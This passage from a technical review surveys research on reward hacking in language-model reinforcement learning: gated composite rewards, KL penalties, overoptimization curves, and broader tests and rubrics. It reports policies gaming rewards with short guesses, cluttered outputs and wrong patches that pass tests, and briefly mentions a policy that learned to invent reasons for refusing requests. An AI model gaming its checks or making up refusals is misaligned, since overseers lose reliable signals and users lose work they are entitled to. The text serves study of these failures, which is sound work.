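Dr. GRPO, by contrast, follows the expected reward in this model, so a side weight of 0.1 would be safe wherever ρ exceeds 0.1. Li and colleagues ran Dr. GRPO on real language models only with equal weights, so they did not test this smaller side weight there.

### Trust-anchored gating

Their own remedy, called trust-anchored gating, uses the reward

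R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

A response that fails the check gets zero, whether or not it earns the side reward. A response that passes gets 1/(1 + λ) without the side reward and 1 with it. The main experiments use λ = 1, which gives the values in the table of rules. As λ increases, the reward for passing alone shrinks towards zero and the gate approaches the minimum rule.

In a group of eight where nothing passes, the gate makes every reward zero, so the advantage of 2.65 disappears and the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues prove that with the gate, the policy in their model converges to always building, from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as η is below 1 and building sometimes passes where decorating would fail.

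To use a gate, developers have to choose which score to trust. They usually know already when one is a test of correctness, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to find out. They train a separate copy of the model on each score alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and use the score whose copy moved least as the anchor. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model. They reason that a score with an easy shortcut will pull the model towards text it would almost never have written before, such as the same bare guess for every problem.

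They measure movement by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which is how much more probable the trained copy's text is under the copy than under the original model. The forward version uses text written by the original model, which hardly ever contains the new shortcut, so it can understate how improbable the shortcut is under the original model. For Qwen3-4B, training on brevity moved the model 4.18 units by the reverse measure and training on correctness moved it 1.01. The order flipped by the forward measure, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. Choosing the reward by the reverse measure gave correctness in every setting where they compared the two on Qwen models.

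This method might choose badly between a checker and a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies gained undeserved credit mainly by writing text that nearly met the criteria. Such text may look much like what the original model wrote, so a lenient judge could move the model very little and look trustworthy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that moving the model only a little doesn't guarantee that a score matches what people want.

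### How the rules performed

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with an answer check as R_P. One side reward gave a point for any response under 200 tokens, and correct solutions are sometimes that short. Another gave a point for any negative final answer, though only about 5% of the problems have one. They measured pass@4, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

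| Reward | Brevity, 4B model | Average length in tokens | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
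| Per-score normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every rule in the table except the gate produced a model that guessed an answer in nine tokens. These models still beat the untrained one, which probably scored so low because most of its responses ran into the 512-token limit, but they solved about two-thirds fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone. The gate reduced accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points compared with training for correctness alone, and it produced the most answers that were both short and correct, 33.2% compared with 11.8% for correctness alone.

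The negative-answer results show that a fixed weight can be unreliable. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked well on the larger model but made the smaller one collapse. Li and colleagues tried side weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and smaller weights only delayed the collapse.

The minimum rule never gives credit for the side reward alone, so something else must explain its failure. It also gives no reward for a correct solution over 200 tokens, while a short, correct guess gets the full reward. About a fifth of the guesses were right, and guessing was apparently easier for the policy than producing short, correct reasoning. Giving some credit for correctness alone therefore seems essential to the gate. The exact amount mattered less, since the gate's accuracy with the brevity reward on the smaller model stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% for λ from 0.25 to 4.

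The Lagrangian run suggests that reasoning is hard to recover once a model has stopped writing it out. After more than half the responses were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, and correctness was the only reward for the rest of the run. The model still ended up giving nine-token guesses. By the time the weight reached zero, it may have been writing so few worked solutions that the correctness reward had almost none to reinforce.

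The same pattern appeared in programming, where the checker ran tests and the side reward favoured programs that finished within 60 milliseconds. For the 4B model, pass@4 was 0.593 with the correctness reward alone, 0.350 with the plain sum and 0.595 with the gate. The gated model's programs also ran somewhat faster than those of the model trained for correctness alone.

The gate doesn't always preserve accuracy so well, and the plain sum doesn't always reduce it so much. On two Llama models, training for correctness alone gave 76.6% accuracy, while the gate with a brevity reward gave 65.7% and 62.7%. On a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the plain sum with a brevity reward reached 57.9%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone and 66.3% for the gate.

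All the side rewards were fixed rules that a trivial output could always satisfy. Li and colleagues chose them to make the conflict clear, and their theorem also assumes that one habit always earns the side reward. A competent judge of layout would score an empty page low, so decorating would take some effort and the checked quality might last longer. But a judge's score can also make the weighting problem more common. The brevity reward gives a failed group nothing to learn from if no response is under 200 tokens, whereas a graded judge will nearly always rank some failed response above the others.

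### Keeping a learned score within bounds

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), uses a checker to sort the responses to each problem into those that pass and those that fail, then rescales a reward model's scores within each set. In the tightest setting, failed responses score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

Suppose two answers pass with reward-model scores of 6 and 2, and two fail with scores of 5 and 1. HERO gives them rewards of 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. The failed answer that scored 5 still gets a much lower reward than the passing answer that scored 2.

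Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model. They tested the trained models on six sets of problems, four of which had easily checked answers. In the other two, a program often can't recognise a correct answer, so GPT-4o graded the responses against the known solutions.

| Reward | Easily checked problems | Problems that are hard to check |
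|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Ordinary weighted sums of the same two scores did no better than the checker alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, accuracy was between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easily checked problems. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder-to-check sets, it was between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone and 73.2% for HERO. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger raised HERO's accuracy on the easily checked problems by 0.8 points and lowered it on HardVerify-Math by 1.8. In this experiment, the method of combining the scores mattered more than the size of the reward model.

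HERO also gives extra weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely, so the comparison with weighted sums doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds. Without the extra weight, HERO still scored 69.4% on HardVerify-Math. The gains were smaller for a second model, OctoThinker-8B, which scored 40.1% on the easily checked problems when trained with HERO and 37.6% when trained with the checker alone.

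The bounds limit the reward model's influence only when a group contains both passes and failures. If every response fails, the rewards run from −0.05 to 0.05, and GRPO scales them up into full-sized advantages, as it did with the side weight of 0.1, so the reward model determines the whole update. Tao and colleagues wanted this effect because the policy would otherwise learn nothing from such groups.

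On HardVerify-Math, accuracy was 62.2% when the reward model ranked neither the passing nor the failed responses, 65.2% when it ranked only the passing ones, 68.4% when it ranked only the failed ones, and 73.2% when it ranked both. One reason for the improvement is that the checker rejects some correct answers, which a reward model could often pick out from the failed responses. In a separate test on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems, the checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones.

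The checker's share of the reward was still important. When Tao and colleagues trained with the reward model alone on problems that were hard to check, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. In the same run, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

HERO's reward model and checker both score whether the mathematics is right, so a high score for a failed answer may reflect real progress towards passing. By contrast, a web page with dead buttons can get a high layout score without being any closer to working. HERO therefore shows that bounds can make a learned score useful for improving correctness, but Tao and colleagues didn't measure whether the solutions became clearer or better written.

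### What a gate leaves to the judge

Suppose a developer puts a layout judge behind the gate and the policy writes eight bakery pages that all pass their button tests. Every page gets a reward of (1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ), where R_A is the judge's score. GRPO removes the constant and the scale, which leaves the same advantages as the judge's score alone. The policy therefore learns to write cluttered pages if the judge scores them higher.

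Groups in which every response passes become more common as the policy improves. With groups of eight, they make up about 0.4% of the total when the policy passes the tests half the time, 43% at a pass rate of 90%, and 92% at 99%. The gate therefore protects correctness early in training, and the judge's scores have more influence on the updates later.

In the earlier toy example, the judge gave misleading appearance twice as much credit as real design. Suppose its score counts only if the policy puts at least five of its ten units of effort into correctness. The policy then puts exactly five units into correctness and the other five into appearance. The value of its work is √5, or 2.24, which is better than the 1.83 it reached without the gate but worse than the 3.16 from rewarding correctness alone. Requiring eight units raises the value to 2.83. The gate limits how much effort the judge's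 score can divert from correctness, but the policy still puts none into real design.

A gate also discards the judge's scores for failed responses, so a clear, well-organised page with one broken button gets the same reward as a blank page. If every page in a group fails, the policy learns nothing about layout from that request, and on hard requests this may happen most of the time. Letting the judge rank the failures, as HERO does, restores that training signal but brings back the risk of rewarding attractive pages that don't work.

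Habits rewarded in passing responses can spread to failed ones, however. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment with the 1.7B model, 38.6% of the responses under the gate were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training for correctness alone. The gate never rewarded brevity in a wrong answer, but a policy can't predict which of its answers will be right, so the habit of writing briefly carried over. Good layout might carry over from working pages to broken ones in the same way, and so might any trick that inflates the judge's score.

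The gate also depends on the accuracy of its checker. If the button tests wrongly reject a working page, that page loses its credit for layout as well as for function, and the policy learns to avoid its design. Many requests have no suitable check. A program can count the words in a letter of condolence, but the count is almost no evidence of the letter's quality, so a gate built on it would leave nearly all assessment of quality to the model judge.

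## Keeping the model close to a reference model

A gate controls whether a page can earn credit for its looks, but the policy still learns from the judge which working pages look good. A KL penalty makes the policy less dependent on the judge by reducing its reward as it moves away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. Supporters expect this to preserve qualities that no score covers, because the policy stays near a model that already had them. The mathematics supports a limited version of this claim, but few experiments have tested it, and several developers have stopped using the penalty.

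### The objective and its optimum

Training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref)

E[r] is the average reward of the policy's outputs, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y sampled from the policy, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every output, and large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

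The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually apply the penalty at each token, while a reward model's score comes at the end of the response. If the reference model gives a token a 1% chance and the policy gives it 50%, the penalty for that token is β × ln 50, or 0.39 when β is 0.1.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has to be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

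π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward, so two outputs with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model. Suppose a bakery web page earns 1 for passing every button test and 0 otherwise, and 70% of the reference model's working pages are legible. Then 70% of the best policy's working pages are also legible, for any penalty weight β above zero. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine how legible the pages are.

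But if only 10% of the reference model's working pages are legible, the penalty keeps the figure at 10%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where the penalty did harm. Without it, training made exploits less common among the accepted answers. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

A judge's score changes the ratio of cluttered to clear pages among those that work, and the penalty limits this change but doesn't prevent it. If 20% of the reference model's working pages are cluttered, and the judge scores cluttered pages 0.2 higher than clear ones, 65% of the optimal policy's working pages are cluttered at β = 0.1 and 40% at β = 0.2.

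### How rare the exploit is

The penalty works best against exploits that the reference model almost never produces. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of 0.0001 and earns a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. The exploit's weight is then 2.2, against almost 1 for everything else, so it makes up 2.2/3.2, or 69%, of the policy's output. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is e^5, or 148, and the exploit's share is 1.5%.

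| Reference probability of the exploit | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.2 | β at which it takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 60% | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.015% | 0.07 |

The right β therefore depends on how rare the exploit is, which a developer can't know before finding it. Suppressing a habit that appears in one in a hundred of the reference model's responses, such as padding an answer with extra headings, takes twice as large a β as suppressing one that appears in one in ten thousand.

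The same arithmetic applies to improvements: if the rare output is an excellent layout instead of an exploit, β = 0.2 also holds it to 1.5%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In its tests of several values of β on a small summarization model, larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but left it less room to explore. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak score from a more trusted reward model.

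In a composite reward, lowering the judge's weight is more selective than raising β. If the exploit fools only the judge, and the judge supplies half the reward, the exploit gains 0.5 instead of 1. At β = 0.1, its share of outputs falls from 69% to 1.5%. Doubling β would reduce it by the same amount, but would also increase the penalty on changes that raise the checked score.

GRPO partly undoes both protections because it usually divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged. If the judge's scores for eight working pages have a standard deviation of 0.02, the division multiplies the differences between them by 50. The penalty then has only a fiftieth of the strength relative to the raw scores that β would otherwise give it. It is therefore weakest in the groups where GRPO magnifies trivial differences between pages.

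The optimum is also where unlimited training would lead, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. With 1,000 responses per update, an exploit with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in ten updates. But when it appears in a group of 16 responses where the other 15 get zero reward, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, so the policy may learn it quickly.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

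The penalty became common in training on human preferences, where a reward model supplies the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how such a score fails as the policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score.

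The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed the curve

d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula, the score peaks when ln d equals a/b − 1. It returns to its starting value when d is e times as large as at the peak, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later and was gentler. The size of the policy mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same distance.

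Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy stopped at an earlier point on the same curve. At any given distance from the reference model, the penalty raised the small model's score but did not measurably raise the large model's score. They liken the effect to early stopping and warn that it may depend heavily on training settings.

They also found that KL distance alone doesn't predict the damage. Picking the best of many samples from the original model improved the large model's score with a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. A targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while keeping KL divergence small, which is also a reason to be cautious about choosing an anchor score by KL distance, as Li and colleagues do.

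*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Correcting for response length in those methods didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. Penalising a known symptom such as length is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the optimisation.

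Neither study can show what happens to a quality that is missing from both the reward and the final evaluation. Gao and colleagues used the large reward model's score as their measure of quality, so anything that didn't affect that score could have deteriorated without changing the curve.

### When errors have heavy tails

The exploit in the earlier example earned a reward of at most 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail much more badly when undeserved rewards have no upper limit. The result depends on how quickly reward errors become less likely as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, which makes enormous errors more likely.

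In the proof, the policy copies the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally writes an output with an enormous error. For example, if ordinary outputs earn about 0 and, with probability 1/t, the policy writes an output that earns t, these rare outputs add about 1 to the average reward. The reference model writes such an output with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

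| Reward of the rare output, t | How often the policy writes it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can gain the same average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero, and it can raise the average reward without limit by producing more extreme outputs. Its real quality stays at the reference model's level because it behaves like the reference model almost all the time. No positive β prevents this. With light-tailed errors, any given gain in average reward requires a minimum KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of real quality, and real quality has no upper bound, the optimal policy's real quality grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

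Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences and searching for ones with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best sequence the search found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that they couldn't search every sequence and that future reward models might behave differently.

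Checker and rubric scores are bounded, so composite rewards built only from them avoid the result. HERO, by Tao and colleagues, also avoids it by rescaling a reward model's scores to fixed bounds. GRPO limits the effect of an extreme reward too, since no response in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65. However, as the example showed, an exploit with a bounded reward can still come to make up 69% of the policy's output.

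Even when a judge's errors are light-tailed, optimizing its score can lower quality if the errors depend on quality. If the answers that the judge overrates most tend to be worse than average, as when padding earns credit for completeness, then training toward those answers lowers quality even though no single error is enormous. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this explains the declining scores reported by Gao and colleagues.

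### A penalty that depends on the quality of the reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) connects the strength of the penalty to how well the reward tracks what people want. It defines a reward as a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true objective is positive on behaviour that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had.

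In a simulated motorway, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. A policy that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps with its cars. Traffic on the motorway then moves fast while everyone else waits, so average speed no longer correlates with short journeys.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward:

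(1/ρ) × (G − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

G is the gain in the proxy reward, in standard deviations of that reward, and χ² measures how far the policy has moved. If ρ is 0.8 and the square root of χ² is 1, a gain of 0.9 guarantees a true improvement of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. A gain of 0.5 at the same distance does not guarantee any improvement, because the bound is below zero.

The theorem suggests subtracting the square root of χ² from the proxy reward, with a coefficient proportional to √(1 − ρ²). This factor is 0.87 when the correlation ρ is 0.5 and 0.31 when it is 0.95, so a more strongly correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, also notes that the policy should stay closer to the reference when the correlation is weak. In a composite reward, a judge that improves the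 overall correlation would allow the policy to move further from the reference. Estimating ρ would require people to rate a sample of the reference model's outputs for everything they care about, including the qualities that no check measures.

The χ² divergence also penalizes increases in rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising a style from 20% to 40% of outputs gives a KL divergence of 0.10, while raising the one-in-10,000 exploit to 69% gives 5.7, about 55 times as much. For the same two changes, the square root of χ² is 0.5 and 69, a ratio of nearly 140. This makes it easier to allow ordinary changes while blocking extreme ones, although it also penalizes rare improvements more heavily.

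Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties with five random seeds each. For the language model, a small reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

| Training | True reward of the language model |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented a severe loss, and the choice between them made little difference. The figures are for the best coefficient for each penalty, and a developer who can't measure the true reward might choose a worse one. The policies trained with penalties also improved only slightly on the reference policy.

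The penalties differed more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a KL penalty on individual actions left the true reward at −73.4, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6. A χ² penalty on the combinations of states and actions that the policy reached raised the true reward to −47.6. Repeated doses slightly below the reference policy's can lead to dangerous glucose levels, even though a penalty on each dose stays small. For a single response from a language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

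### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, leaves out the KL penalty. It argues that training on human preferences aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas learning to write long chains of reasoning requires moving it far. *DAPO* also scores answers by a fixed rule, 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, which avoids the reward-model errors that the penalty is meant to limit.

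*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more practical reason for dropping the penalty on moving away from the reference model. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result, so recent recipes with rule-based rewards, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have abandoned it. The paper warns that leaving it out risks reward hacking when a reward model or a judge supplies the score.

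These reasons make sense if accuracy is the only goal. They don't apply to qualities outside the reward, which are at greatest risk when a model moves far from its starting point. A team that compares runs only by accuracy in mathematics would see the accuracy lost to the penalty but not any readability it preserved.

Researchers who train on judged scores have sometimes dropped the penalty too. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that, after a certain amount of training, results were better without it. As training continued with the penalty, scores fell on some criteria, such as how detailed and specific a proposed solution was. The rubrics rewarded these qualities, so the comparison doesn't show what happened to unrewarded ones. Liu and colleagues, whose policies learned to invent reasons for refusing requests, also left the penalty out by default because they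 hadn't seen it improve performance.

The penalty can also make a checker's random errors more harmful. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors mostly just slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty or has a fixed budget. The formula for the optimum suggests why. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers. If the gap falls from 1 to 0.75, the optimum at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 43 instead of 148. Longer training could make up for the weaker signal without a penalty, but not with one, because the optimum itself is worse.

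### Restoring the penalty and resetting the reference

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) restores the penalty for moving away from the reference model and uses it in unusually long training runs. Its starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, could already write coherent reasoning, so staying close to it was less of a drawback than it would be for a model that had yet to learn this. The paper reports that the penalty kept training stable and outputs varied, and suggests that it also limits overfitting to spurious rewards.

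As training continued, the penalty began to outweigh the reward, and the policy's updates became smaller. *Scaling Up RL* therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. The penalty drops to zero and learning can resume.

A reset also makes everything the policy has learned part of the new reference, including its exploits. In the example with a reference probability of 0.0001, training to the optimum at β = 0.2 raises the exploit's probability to 1.5%. If the developer then makes this policy the new reference and trains to the optimum again, the probability rises to 69%, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. A third round raises it to 99.7%. Resetting therefore protects unchecked qualities only if someone inspects the policy before each reset.

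Updating the reward model during training may help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it on fresh comparisons k times would raise the final score from the large model by b × d × ln k. They assume, without testing it, that a and b stay the same each time and that the distances add together.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives another explanation for why resets help. It finds that they lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward, and that reward models are more accurate there. The paper then penalises the size of the policy's gradient directly instead of using a KL penalty, which gave better results in its experiments. The gradient penalty kept a small policy from fooling a judge of school mathematics, and another from concentrating on the format of its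 answers when the reward combined checks of format and correctness.

The theory behind this method assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and it doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward is wrong. Ordinary leniency might create one. For example, if a judge gives slightly more credit to almost any longer answer, the reward could change smoothly with length and still favour padding.

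Stopping early is simpler than any of these methods. It would have helped in the earlier toy case, where true value fell only after training began to take effort away from design. DeepSeek-AI applied the same idea by using preference scores only briefly. But stopping early also ends progress on the checked task, and choosing when to stop requires a measure of quality that the reward doesn't include.

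### Tests with and without the penalty

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) report the closest published test of whether the KL penalty preserves qualities the reward doesn't measure. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles images and text, on reasoning problems, rewarding correct answers and correct format. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher at most steps on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, but later in training its score began to fall while the score of the model with the penalty kept rising. On general benchmarks outside the training task, the model with the penalty did consistently better, and its results varied less during training.

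Hong and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, so they relaxed the penalty only for correct answers to hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, that answer gets 29% of the usual penalty, and if four are correct, each correct answer gets 74%.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After training with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (reasoning) | 57.8 | 66.2 |
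| MathVerse (reasoning) | 34.7 | 41.6 |
| MMStar (general) | 54.1 | 61.3 |
| MMMU (general) | 47.6 | 48.9 |

The full method also penalises long wrong answers more heavily, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxed penalty. The general benchmarks measure abilities the training didn't target, such as answering questions about images in other subjects, but not whether the answers were clear, relevant or well written.

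No published experiment appears to measure these unchecked qualities in runs that differ only in whether they use a KL penalty, with either a checker or a composite reward. Hong and colleagues' results make it plausible that the penalty would preserve them, since a model that loses the ability to answer other questions may also lose the ability to write clearly. But a model can keep its general knowledge while its answers become longer and more cluttered, and benchmark accuracy would not reveal the change.

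## Widening what the checks and rubrics cover

A KL penalty can preserve a quality only if the reference model already had it. The remaining response is to score more qualities by adding tests, turning written requirements into programs and making rubrics more complete. Supporters reason that once the reward measures a quality, a policy that neglects it loses reward. The evidence for this is strongest where a program can test a requirement exactly. Better rubrics also raise scores, but mostly those given by another rubric or judge.

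### More tests for the same task

A few tests can miss many faults in a program. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2023 study in which measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% with 80 times as many tests.

Stricter tests don't necessarily produce a better model, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran GRPO on a small coding model with two rewards, keeping the 250 tasks, random seeds and computing budget the same. One reward used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points because they accepted programs that the larger set rejected. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang's preregistered analysis put the upper limit of the difference at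 0.75.

Zhang also audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward in this way and confirmed that 48% were wrong, so failing the larger set of tests did not prove that a program was wrong. The share of undeserved passes stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The model therefore doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests, though a larger model, or one trained for more than 400 steps, might. Both sets of tests checked only whether programs gave the right output. More tests of that kind would make the reward for correctness more accurate but would not measure readability or speed.

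Tests can protect other qualities if someone writes them for that purpose. For example, a program can often test for a security lapse once someone has noticed it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had therefore used to train a coding agent. Two model reviewers judged between 6.4% and 10.5% of the 873 patches that differed from the reference fix to be wrong. One patch removed a login service's checks for a secure connection and a valid signature method. A wider search brought the total to 324 wrong fixes, and for 290 of them Rajan obtained a new test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails.

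### Tests that are themselves wrong

Because writing tests by hand is slow, developers increasingly ask language models to do it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches that the existing tests for SWE-bench Verified had accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behavior. A policy trained on such tests would lose reward for correct work.

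Asking another model to approve the tests didn't solve the problem. The judge model assessed whether each test would block its wrong patch, and Rajan then ran the tests. Of the 61 approvals that running the tests could confirm or refute, 30 were mistaken. In one run, the new tests had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks according to the judge, but only one repair was real.

Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a much better result, with nine of eleven tasks repaired, because it cites an earlier version of Rajan's study that relied on the judge's verdicts. The revised study also lowers the share of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a wrong patch from 28.5% to 22.4% of 49 tasks, because the supposedly wrong patch was actually correct on three of the 14 tasks originally counted. The share rises to 57.8% with a stronger model as the attacker.

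Rajan's remedy is to keep a test only if the correct patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This works for repairs to existing software, where a correct patch is available, but a new bakery page usually has no correct version to run the tests on.

Even rare errors in the tests add up when a page has to pass every one. If each test wrongly rejects 2% of good pages, and these errors are independent, 94% of good pages pass three tests but only 12% pass 105. Rewarding the share of tests passed avoids this problem, but a page with one disastrous fault can still score 99%.

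### Rules for style, speed and format

Programs can also score some of the qualities that reviewers complain about. A linter, which inspects code without running it, can report formatting faults and missing type labels, two of the defects that METR's staff recorded in patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A timer can score speed. In the *RLPF* runs, rewarding speed cut the share of correct programs that were no faster than a baseline by more than half. Requests for prose often contain checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a phrase to include.

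Training only on requirements that code can check can damage other qualities. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the same starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-32B. One run used only constraints that Python code can verify.

| Training | IFEval (explicit instructions) | Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) | Arena-Hard (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
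| Executable constraints only | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics for rewritten prompts | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

The model trained on constraints followed explicit instructions better, but its answers to difficult prompts and its creative writing got worse. This before-and-after comparison, which most studies of verifiable rewards lack, supports the worry that training on checks can erode qualities the checks don't measure. Arena-Hard relies on a model judge, which a policy trained on judged rewards may learn to fool. The run on executable constraints had no judge in its reward, so its losses are harder to dismiss than the gains in the last row.

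*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such constraints with two judged scores. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt. A smaller model separately extracts a few permitted kinds of requirement, such as length, keywords, language and list format, and turns them into short programs. The judge assesses anything that depends on meaning.

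During training, the judge marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or not met, and also rates the whole response from 0 to 10. The code score is the share of programs that the response passes. With all three scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

(rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

The weight α falls from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues expect the overall rating to be most useful early on, when responses to the same prompt still differ widely in quality. If a prompt has no checkable requirement, they leave out the code score and divide by 1 + α.

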